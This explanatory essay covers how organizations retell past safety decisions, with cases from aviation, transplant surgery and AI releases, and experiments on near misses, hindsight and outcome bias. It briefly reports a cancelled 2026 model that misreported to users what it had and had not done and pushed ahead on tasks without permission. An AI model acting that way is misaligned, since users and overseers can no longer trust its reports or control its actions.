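# How organizations' retold safety histories shape later risk tolerance

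## What is a safety history, and what is it made of?

A safety history is the set of accounts an organization gives, internally or publicly, of its past decisions about danger. Airlines, chemical plants, space agencies and AI companies all have one. It includes the accident every new recruit hears about, the launch that went well despite an engineer's opposition, and the product managers kept off the market. People recall these stories when a similar decision comes up, and if a story has changed in the retelling, they may decide differently.

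In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model, GPT-2, but held back the full version for fear of misuse, then published it in steps. No disaster followed. OpenAI's March 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, gives the episode as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reported that Brundage remembered the decision as sound practice, for which many security experts had thanked the company. OpenAI and Brundage agree on most of what happened but disagree about what sort of decision it was, and so about what anyone should do the next time a model looks worrying.

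### From an event to a release threshold

The word "history" covers four different things here, and arguments like that one get muddled when people slide between them.

1. The *event* is what happened: people ran tests, someone objected, someone with authority said yes or no.
2. The *record* is what people wrote down at the time, such as test results, minutes, emails and announcements. For GPT-2 it includes OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, the announcement of 14 February 2019, which has a section on release strategy.
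3. The *account* is a later telling of the event, in a speech, a training session, a blog post or a conversation over lunch.
4. The *precedent* is the past decision at work in a new one, as a reason or as a yardstick.

The chain ends in a *release threshold*, the level of danger or lack of evidence at which a company delays or refuses a release. This threshold may be written or unwritten.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is the event. The test results and any meeting notes about the decision belong to the record. Suppose that in 2028 one manager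 recalls losing a whole release over a bit of overeagerness, while another recalls catching a bad model just in time. Those are two accounts. If either manager goes on to say that a new model is no worse than Astra was, the account has become a precedent, and how much dishonesty the company tolerates will depend partly on which account people believe.

The record of an event is incomplete from the start. In *Organizational Learning*, an influential review of how organizations use experience, Levitt and March (1988) point out that much experience goes unrecorded because recording it costs too much. They also describe organizations declaring that some exceptions to a rule are not precedents, which lets managers bend the rule without changing it. But such a declaration works only on people who know about it. Someone who hears ten years later that the company once shipped without the usual test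 may never hear that everyone had agreed not to treat it as a precedent.

The story can depart most freely from the documents when someone turns the record into an account. The teller chooses where to begin, which facts to keep, and which other case to use as a comparison. Listeners then tend to assume that earlier events caused later ones, as Suddaby, Israelsen and colleagues (2023) note in *Rhetorical History as Institutional Work*, in their review of research on how organizations use the past. Safety decisions are especially prone to this because the outcome that matters is often something that did not happen. If a company holds a product back and no harm follows, either the caution prevented the harm or there was no harm to prevent. The documents of the time may not settle which, since nobody saw what would have happened if the company had released the product. People telling either GPT-2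 story can quote the same announcement.

An accurate account of a past decision can still be a bad precedent. Anyone who applies it has to judge that the new case resembles the old one, and a short retelling can easily leave out the conditions that made the old decision sensible, such as a weak model or a small group of users.

A retold safety history may ultimately shift the burden of proof. Brundage complained that the 2025 post treated worries as alarmist until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping", as Nolan quotes him. A company can move its risk threshold this way without changing its written rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term *normalization of deviance* describes a threshold that moves through repetition, as an anomaly gradually comes to count as acceptable.

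### Where an organization keeps its past

*Organizational memory* is what an organization retains of its past. Levitt and March locate it in documents and files, operating procedures and rule books, the layout of structures and working relationships, professional standards, the stories people tell, and the shared sense of "the way things are done around here."

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and writer on industrial accidents, was blunter: "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." His remark inspired the *Lessons Learned Database*, a collection of major incidents in the process industries from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE).

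Kletz is about half right, if Levitt and March are correct. Routines outlive the people who devised them, but they give newcomers, in Levitt and March's phrase, "the lessons, but not the history". A new operator learns that a pressure test takes two hours, but not what went wrong when it took one. This is a serious loss for a safety rule, because someone who knows only the rule cannot easily tell when it has stopped applying or what relaxing it would risk.

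*The strategic use of historical narratives*, a theoretical paper on how managers use company history, describes a version of this problem at the Swedish truck maker Scania. Scania's modular design system was so successful that employees came to take the philosophy behind it for granted. Newer employees kept the system but focused on standardization, which was only part of the idea, and quality problems followed. Managers responded by producing a booklet on the history of the approach and using it to teach new staff. Handelsbanken, a bank that dates from 1871, has lost more of its history. Its managers and employees refer only to the years since the 1970s, when the bank remade itself around decentralization, so their account leaves out nearly a century of good and bad decisions.

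When staff leave, they take with them what nobody wrote into a rule, such as why a decision was made, who argued against it, and how close it was. Levitt and March expect the loss to be greater where many newcomers arrive, or where the people who should teach them lack time or standing. OpenAI is a plausible example. Nolan reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Everyone who joined the company after 2019 knows about the GPT-2 decision only second-hand.

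Versions of a story that lose out sometimes survive in subgroups of an organization. Levitt and March call these "deviant memories", and they regain influence when power inside the organization changes hands. Brundage's account of GPT-2's release resembles one, except that he had already left OpenAI when he published it on X.

People may fail to recall a lesson when they need it, even if it is on file. They retrieve recent and frequently used routines more readily than old ones. This probably works against decisions to hold something back, because people rarely make them but often practice the routine for an ordinary release.

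### Rhetorical history

Much of this drift could happen without anyone intending it, but *rhetorical history* is deliberate. In *Rhetorical history as a source of competitive advantage*, Suddaby, Foster and Quinn Trank (2010) defined it as "the strategic use of the past as a persuasive strategy" for managing a firm's key stakeholders (the staff, customers, investors or regulators whose support it needs). Their interest was commercial, and they argued that skill in managing history can itself be a rare resource that rivals struggle to imitate.

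The idea depends on distinguishing the past, which is everything that happened, from history, which is someone's interpretation of a small part of it. With repetition, an interpretation can become what sociologists call a social fact, meaning that people who never saw the event take the story as given and act accordingly. In a 2023 review, Suddaby and colleagues sort the research into four recurring themes, each with a fairly direct counterpart in safety.

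- *Continuity and change.* When Procter & Gamble adopted three-year financial targets, a practice it had long disavowed, executives presented the move as true to the company's old commitment to growth. An AI company that loosens a release rule could likewise describe the new rule as what it had meant all along.
- *Similarity and difference.* These stories settle who "we" are. A French aeronautics firm left American and German contributions out of its internal communications and so reinforced its French identity. A company whose staff see themselves as the careful ones has a comparable reason to remember its delays and pass over its hurried launches.
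- *Winners and losers.* Here history is a resource in competition. The example nearest to safety is a dispute over North American standards for lightning protection, which McGaughey studied in 2013. The standards were a century old and kept a newer technology out. They survived largely because their defenders appealed to "historical precedent" and so raised doubts about the scientific evidence for the new technology. A representative of the Department of the Army invoked more than 200 years of observation.
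- *Morality and immorality.* Tellers cast heroes and villains. The large American tobacco companies spread a false account of the science on smoking and, as Coraiola and Derry found in 2020, had to preserve the true one internally, and pass it on to new managers and lawyers, in order to keep suppressing it.

The tobacco companies lied, and Burger King's managers, in another of the review's cases, promoted a risky expansion abroad with a false story that such expansion had always been central to the company. But a persuasive account need not be false. The brewer Carlsberg based its identity claims on evidence from its archives, and Scania's booklet was an attempt to recover an earlier meaning. According to *The strategic use of historical narratives*, a narrative must be coherent and have some grounding in the past to persuade anyone. Suddaby and colleagues add that culture limits what a teller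 can credibly claim. Listeners ask whether the teller has the standing to speak for the past, and whether the story fits their values and their other beliefs about the past.

These limits are weak protection against distortion because they test plausibility, and an account can pass all of them while omitting the decisive fact. A retelling's persuasiveness is therefore not evidence for or against its accuracy, which has to be checked against the record.

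### How AI companies decide on a release

An AI *model* is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT, and a company can release one in several ways. It may publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, after which anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Or it may keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which it can restrict or withdraw. For riskier systems, OpenAI in 2025 also mentioned limiting access to trusted users and releasing tools that the AI developed instead of the AI itself. *Staged release* means publishing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with checks in between. *Iterative deployment* is OpenAI's name for releasing successive systems and learning about safety from their use.

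A company can also use a model extensively without releasing it. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described unreleased systems far more powerful than the public ones. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these systems safely, and that one proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A later claim that "we held it back" may therefore describe a model that nobody uses or one that the company's own researchers use every day.

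Companies differ in who decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a Safety and Security Committee in the non-profit that controls OpenAI can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. At Anthropic, a trust designed to have five members with no financial stake can appoint four of the seven directors, but the company's share prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

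Most of the public record is in two kinds of document. A *frontier safety policy*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. This policy is the written form of the release threshold. A *system card* describes the tests the company ran on a particular model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. SB 53, a law that California passed in 2025, now gives frontier safety policies legal weight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

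The documents omit much of the decision-making. Someone has to choose what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that no rule compels companies to disclose these choices as decisions. An outsider checking a later account against the record may find the test results but not the argument over them. The written threshold also changes. OpenAI describes revision as a built-in principle of its framework, meant to keep safety approaches from becoming entrenched after they are obsolete. That is sensible, but it means people will regularly argue over where to set the threshold, using past decisions as part of their evidence.

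It is unclear whether retold histories make companies bolder or more careful. Brundage feared that the new GPT-2 story would make OpenAI less careful, while the lightning standards show an appeal to the past keeping something new out. Even a single episode can support either lesson. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model built for long-running tasks had failed, during limited internal use, in ways that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", a lesson that favours putting the next model into limited use early. A colleague with the same facts could conclude that the model needed harder tests before any employee used it, and so favour making staff wait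 for the next one.

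## How can a story about the past change the risk an organization accepts?

People could draw opposite lessons from OpenAI's paused model because a single episode provides little evidence. Organizations that run dangerous technology well always have this problem, since they have few disasters to learn from and their staff draw large conclusions from a handful of events. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organizations turn such rare events into interpretations of history. Together with Levitt and March's broader theory, their work helps explain how retelling an event can change the risk people accept when nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

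### Learning from events that rarely happen

March and colleagues reviewed two strategies. An organization can more richly experience an event it had, or it can simulate events that did not happen to it.

Richer experience means treating an accident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. The Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022), which applies these ideas to aviation, suggests breaking one event into smaller ones, studying how they connect, and comparing how people with different expertise interpret them. Applied to OpenAI's paused model, this approach gives separate lessons about the evaluations, the pause and the return to use, since people could have got any one right and the others wrong.

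Simulation treats what happened as one draw from a distribution of possible events. Two aircraft that pass 100 meters apart might have collided with slightly different timing. The collision that almost happened is a *near-history*. To construct a *hypothetical history*, which departs further from the facts, someone asks what small change would have led to disaster and how likely that change was. Levitt and March see an advantage in hypothetical catastrophes because they are less polarizing than real ones, after which disputes over responsibility and liability confuse the inferences people draw. But hypothetical histories also add error, because nobody can check what would have happened.

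A near miss is also hard to interpret. An avoided collision is evidence both that aircraft can get dangerously close and that pilots can cope when they do. In *Warning, or False Alarm?*, Sandman argues that how people interpret a near miss depends on whether they know roughly how many occur for each accident. Safety professionals who know this ratio take another near miss as a warning, while someone who doesn't can just as easily take it for a false alarm. AI companies probably lack such a ratio because their systems change too quickly for anyone to establish a stable one.

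Some incidents become critical, meaning that people keep returning to them. The amount of harm is one reason, but a harmless incident can also become critical if it reveals a hazard nobody had considered. An incident can also change which cases people compare. *Learning What is Similar* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) models people who judge the chance of an event from past cases, give more weight to similar cases, and learn from experience which similarities matter. In this model, a single precedent can change beliefs by more than its effect on the statistics. GPT-2 is only one release among many, but it gave people the category of models withheld for fear of misuse, in which they could place later releases.

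Staff also have to agree on what an incident meant before they can act on the lesson together. March and colleagues contrast this need with the need to interpret history correctly, and they do not promise that the methods they observed will meet either. The two needs can conflict, because dropping an awkward detail makes a story easier to agree on but may make it wrong. Levitt and March warn that once people share an interpretation, they tend to keep it despite considerable contrary evidence.

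In Levitt and March's theory, organizational behavior is *history-dependent*. Routines are based more on interpretations of the past than on forecasts, and people match procedures to situations more than they calculate consequences. A release team working this way first asks what the company did last time, then considers what could go wrong. Changing the accepted account of what the company did can therefore change the team's decision.

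### When absence of harm passes for proof of safety

Levitt and March use the term *superstitious learning* for cases in which people feel sure they have learned something but have misidentified the link between their actions and the results. It is common when almost any action would have turned out well, as happens when a danger is rare. For example, a company releases a system despite some doubts, no harm appears, and people credit the decision. At the next release they cite the result as evidence that such systems are safe.

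A short calculation shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose a company has made 20 comparable releases without a failure, and that each had the same independent chance *p* of failing. The probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^20. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

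Twenty clean releases do not rule out a failure rate of about 14%, or one release in seven. That figure is an upper bound, not a best guess. Laplace's rule of succession is one simple way to get a best guess. If every failure rate is considered equally likely at the start, the chance that the next release fails after *n* clean ones is 1/(*n* + 2).

| Releases without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible at 95% confidence | Laplace's estimate for the next release |
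|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

A company normally has other evidence, such as test results, which may justify much more confidence than these figures do. But a story of only "we released it and nothing happened" adds little to that evidence, and relying on it means assuming that someone would have noticed any harm.

The calculation also depends on whether the past and present situations are comparable. Georgetown University describes the crash of Southwest Flight 1455 at Burbank, California, in March 2000. The pilots made a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach, which had worked before, but the runway was relatively short for a Boeing 737. The aircraft broke through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Investigators concluded that a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident.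 The earlier landings were evidence of how the approach worked on the runways where pilots had used it.

As with the shorter runway, the old bound does not carry over to a more capable AI model. A company that has released 20 models without harm, none of which could help anyone build a weapon, has learned almost nothing about the risk of releasing one that can. The old bound also does not carry over when a company removes a safeguard. If it released all 20 models in stages, its clean record is evidence only about staged releases, and skipping the stages because of that record would remove one of the conditions that may have produced it.

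Comparing only close matches shrinks the sample. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses a model in which people choose whatever worked best in the most similar past experiences, where similarity includes the recent run of outcomes. In one of the paper's illustrations, a risky option occasionally brings a large loss. At the 64th choice, people who have not just seen a loss can draw on about 44 similar experiences. Those who have just seen one are likely to have fewer than five, so they are likely to give rare losses too little weight. A release team faces the same trade-off when it chooses between counting many loosely similar models and a few very similar ones, and both sets may lack the failure that matters.

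Seeing colleagues take risks that turn out well can make people accept more risk, just as their own good outcomes can. In *It's not necessarily science based*, an interview study of heart and lung transplantation in the UK, a consultant surgeon describes becoming less conservative about accepting organs: "Now I push more." This was partly because the surgeon had seen colleagues choose more marginal donors without much problem for their patients. The surgeon may well be right, since patients can also die when a usable organ is refused. But a few good outcomes cannot show how often such choices go badly, and if surgeons are reassured by each other's willingness to take risks, the whole group's idea of a normal risk can shift.

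### How the yardstick moves

Organizations judge results against a target, or *aspiration level*, which *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* defines as the reference point that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. Levitt and March report that researchers most commonly assume the target follows past performance, for instance as a moving average. This is often harmless for sales targets, but when the target concerns danger, it means the risk an organization accepted recently becomes the standard for the risk it accepts next.

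Suppose reviewers can approve a risk up to 10% above the last accepted level, and they approve the full increase each time. After ten reviews, the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the original. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident more than doubles by the eighth review and reaches about 2.6 in 1,000 by the tenth. Each increase is only 10%, which is probably less than most safety tests can detect. If reviewers instead measured the 10% limit from the original level, the risk after ten reviews would be at most 1.1 times the original.

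Retelling helps shift the standard for acceptable risk by replacing the old reference point. By the third review, what began as an exception may have become "the level we fly at". A newcomer who compares the tenth proposal with the ninth is following the organization's practice correctly, and only the record of the first decision would show how far the standard has moved.

Small changes to the standard add up to a steady rise in risk only when something pushes them in one direction, such as a schedule, a competitor, or a run of harmless outcomes that makes each relaxation look justified. If reviewers were as likely to tighten the standard as to loosen it, the changes would largely cancel out. Levitt and March expect frequent small changes to produce random drift, because each change alters the situation before anyone has understood the previous one. An accident can push the other way, leaving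 an organization to compare everything with the time it was most afraid.

A fixed reference point may also preserve a bad early guess, or a limit that better safeguards have made unnecessary. An organization can revise the limit openly and still report how each new risk compares with both the last accepted level and the original one.

### Who has to prove what

A story can also change a decision without changing the estimated risk or the written limit, by changing which side has to prove its case. Suppose a company will tolerate at most a 5% chance that a model causes serious harm, and its tests show only that the chance is between 1% and 10%. If those who want to release the model must show that it is safe enough, they fail because the risk could be above 5%, and the company delays. If those who object must show that it is too dangerous, they fail because the risk could be below 5%, and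 the company releases it.

Levitt and March do not discuss burdens of proof, but their account of routines suggests how the burden could move:

1. The company has no precedent for a release of this kind, so its supporters have to make a case for it.
2. The release goes ahead and no harm follows. People retell it as a success.
3. Repetition turns the decision into a routine. Some employees now have the job of carrying it out, and they become its advocates.
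4. A later release looks like an instance of the routine and needs no special justification. Anyone who wants to stop it has to explain why this case is different.

By the last step, the objector may need evidence that only an accident could provide. Engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* faced a demand for this kind of evidence. Brundage complained that the retold GPT-2 story would put people worried about AI in the same position.

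When supporters must prove that a release is safe, poor testing delays it, so they have a reason to pay for better tests. Shifting the burden of proof to objectors, who must then show that the release is dangerous, weakens that incentive because poor testing makes it easier to proceed.

Feedback adds to the pressure to launch. According to *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, results tend to be more salient when they are closer in time and within the organization. A delayed launch upsets colleagues this quarter, whereas the harm it might prevent could fall on strangers years later. But precedent can also favor caution. Once a company has held back one model, people who want to release a similar one may have to explain why it should be treated differently, much as the inventors of newer lightning protection had to argue against a century of established standards.

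### Which episodes people retell

All of these effects depend on which events make it into the stories, and events that nobody noticed cannot. LSE's *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of airline safety investigators, describes a flight controller who almost confuses two call signs and barely avoids catastrophe without recognizing the danger or leaving a trace.

Forgetting even one failure makes a record look much stronger. With one failure in 21 releases, the highest failure rate compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence is about 21%. If people stop telling the story of the failure, the record appears to be 20 releases without one, and the bound falls to 14%. Leaving out early history similarly changes the baseline against which people judge risk. Someone whose account begins at the fifth of ten reviews will see that risk has grown by about 60% since then, but will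 miss the earlier increases.

A less obvious bias makes sound warnings look like false alarms. Suppose an engineer objects whenever the chance of disaster reaches 10%, which most people would think reasonable, and managers always overrule the objection. About nine times out of ten, nothing happens and the engineer looks like an alarmist. The engineer would not be vindicated if managers heeded the warning either, because nobody sees a disaster that was averted. A company can therefore accumulate true stories about needless worry even when the engineer's judgment was sound. Those stories make it harder for the next person who objects to persuade managers.

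Stories also tend to leave out how often people did the dangerous thing. The Flight Safety Foundation illustrates the problem with two air traffic control sectors. In sector Blue, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, compared with 50% in sector Red. But aircraft in Blue spend 70% of their flight time climbing or descending, and aircraft in Red only 10%. Incidents in Red are therefore nine times as frequent per hour of climb or descent as per hour of level flight, while in Blue the two rates are equal. Workshop audiences usually pick Blue as the sector with the bigger problem with vertical movement, because its share of incidents is higher. Even an accurate collection of memorable incidents can't correct this mistake without the flight hours.

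Power also affects which stories an organization retells. Levitt and March note that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on others or on outside forces, while their internal opponents do the reverse. New leaders usually judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did.

The bias can also favor caution. People react more strongly to bad outcomes than to good ones, and investigators study accidents in far more detail than ordinary successful work. An organization that keeps retelling its one disaster may overestimate that danger and neglect others. Experiments on near misses and hindsight give some idea of which tendency is stronger under controlled conditions.

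### When relying on precedent is rational

Levitt and March still defend learning from history, despite all these ways it can go wrong. They find adequate evidence that lessons stored in routines help organizations act intelligently, and they argue that learning from history should be compared with other ways of deciding, such as bargaining or fresh analysis, which also produce mistakes. A company that argued every release from first principles would spend its reviewers' time on settled questions, and its answers might depend on who attended the meeting. Precedent makes it easier to treat similar cases alike, and a manager who wants an exception for a favorite project has to explain it.

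Precedent can also preserve knowledge that no current employee could reproduce. Levitt and March cite studies of aircraft production in which the labor cost of each airframe fell as the total number built rose, following the formula *C*ₙ = *C*₁*n*^(−*a*), where *C*ₙ is the cost of the *n*th airframe and *a* measures the rate of improvement. If *a* is 0.32, every doubling of output cuts the cost by about 20%. Much of the improvement came from accumulated experience, which a factory would have lost by ignoring its past.

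Aircraft builders made many similar products and could see the cost of each one, advantages that a company guarding against catastrophe usually lacks. Relying on precedent is most reasonable when conditions are roughly like theirs, with past cases that resemble the new one in whatever could cause the harm and are numerous enough for the harm to have shown up. It also helps if a mistake is easy to undo. For example, a company can reasonably rely on precedent for a small update to a model that it runs on its own servers, if the safeguards and abilities are the same as in the last 50 versions. Precedent is a poor basis for publishing the weights of a more capable model, because the step is irreversible and the earlier releases may not be comparable.

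When there are only one or two past cases, the reasons behind a decision may be more useful than its result. If GPT-2 turned out to be harmless because its writing was too poor to help a propagandist, that is a good reason to worry less about other weak models, but not about one that writes well.

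## What do experiments on near misses, hindsight and retelling show?

To learn from the reasons for a past decision, and not just from its result, people have to keep the two apart. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly by giving students short written cases. In related experiments, people pass a warning from person to person while researchers track which parts of it are retained. Each study covers only part of the path from a past event to a later risk, but some of the effects are large.

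### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, suspected that organizations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky managers about the same as the successful ones, and those whose missions failed significantly lower. The NASA participants were as lenient as the students, which may help explain how the normalization of deviance begins among experts.

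Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, all participants read the same failure data, but only some also read a final paragraph about near misses. In a version with payoffs, students entered each day's operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage. People with the near-miss information were more inclined to choose the riskier option because they felt less at risk.

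It can be reasonable to feel safer after a lucky escape. When nobody knows the failure rate, each harmless outcome is weak evidence that the rate is low, as Laplace's rule implies. But someone who already knows the rate learns nothing about it from another harmless outcome. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that their participants felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimates of the probability of failure. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules. If they are right, an engineer could quote the correct figure at every review and still worry less about failure each year.

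Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes a flood experiment with a similar result. Researchers compared the insurance choices of people who had experienced a near miss with flood damage and people who had not. The near-miss group perceived less risk, even though the researchers had given them information indicating that the risk was high.

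### One event, two descriptions

A near miss, such as a narrowly avoided collision, can reassure people or alarm them. In a piece for PreventionWeb, the near-miss researchers give the example of a mudslide that misses a house only because of how the trees happen to stand. The owner can conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that it will need the same luck next time.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested how people's interpretation of a near miss affects their later decisions. People who interpreted it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazardous situation and made riskier choices, such as taking no precautions, while those who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in three settings (evacuating a home before a hurricane,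 taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water) and among people with different amounts of real expertise.

This is the closest laboratory test of how an account affects later decisions. Tinsley and colleagues varied how people interpreted a near miss, whereas most experiments on learning from experience vary what happened. The two stories about GPT-2 also differ in interpretation. The result of the experiment implies that a company could become more willing to take a risk by settling on the calmer description, without new evidence about the danger.

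The separation between facts and interpretation is not perfect. In a follow-up experiment on hurricanes, salient bad news made a near miss alarming, and bad news is an extra fact as well as a different slant. Real retellings often mix the two as well. People who learned of a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than either people who learned of one with salient bad news or people who had no information about the past. Their general willingness to take risks was the same as everyone else's, but they were more optimistic, which helped explain their choices.

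Figures alone may not correct the sense of safety that a near miss can create, since the people in the flood study had information about a high risk and felt safer anyway. Describing the harm that a near miss did, or almost did, has worked better. A manager who wants staff to stay careful after a lucky escape should probably tell them how close it was before quoting the odds.

Tinsley and colleagues could steer people toward one interpretation of a near miss, but employees usually have to interpret near misses themselves. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, therefore studied how people come to see a near miss as proof of a *resilient* system, which withstood the hazard, or of a *vulnerable* one, which nearly failed. Again, people who saw resilience made riskier decisions, and those who saw vulnerability were more willing to take precautions.

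### What people believe they knew

Hindsight bias affects a different part of an account, the part about what the people involved could have known. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave 367 students at two Israeli universities short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. Some students estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing which had happened. Others read an extra sentence, usually false, that presented one of the four as the true outcome.

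Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people rated the reported outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts students considered relevant. On a seven-point scale, they rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. The average rating was 4.3 among students who did not know the outcome, 5.8 among those who read that the British had won, and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Someone who knows that a release did no harm may therefore sincerely consider the warnings against it minor and leave them out of the story.

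Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to ignore the outcome and answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points. When 94 students guessed the estimates of people who didn't know the outcome, the shift was 8.7 points. Neither shift was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points, so trying to set the outcome aside made little difference.

People also misremember forecasts they really made. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their estimates. The recalled estimates were higher than the originals for events the students believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

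Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found an effect of *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. They also found an effect of 0.40 on judgments about the future in a separate study of 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians in the same experiment, and only a small effect (*d* = 0.12) when they pooled all the comparisons.

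Reviews of the wider research support an effect between these extremes. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. If estimates follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that a random person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. The effect on any one person is modest, but it could matter if everyone at a meeting is biased in the same direction.

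The components of hindsight bias can also change in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own expectations moved 7.2 points toward the outcome, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. So an employee can say "nobody could have seen it coming" while misremembering the forecast. Some of the shift may be a by-product of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments in which the bias appeared alongside better estimates of new objects.

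Hindsight bias is hard to correct, but perhaps not impossible. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might work. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59% in hindsight. When the researchers then asked for their view from before the event, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's students had lowered their estimates much less, perhaps because this experiment asked each person for both views.

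Hindsight can make an organization more careful after an accident, because the old decision looks reckless, or bolder after a harmless release, because the old worry looks foolish. When a danger is rare, harmless outcomes are far more common, which should favor boldness. But Fischhoff found that surprising outcomes shifted the odds people gave by more than expected ones did, so a single accident may outweigh several harmless releases. It is also unclear how far either shift carries into the next decision. Psychologists have long supposed that hindsight makes people more confident in later judgments, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no earlier empirical evidence for this.

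### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the rater has all the information the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man could have a bypass operation that would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case online with 692 people.

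| Who decided, and when | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if the patient died or the operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Doctor, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the 1988 study, each student rated the decision with both endings. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably hid some of the bias. Aiyer and colleagues gave each person only one ending. They found effects of *d* = 1.10 when the doctor decided and 0.77 when the patient did. The original effects were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the figures hard to compare. Aiyer and colleagues tested only one case. No group rated the decision without an ending, so it is unclear how much success raises a rating and how much failure lowers it.

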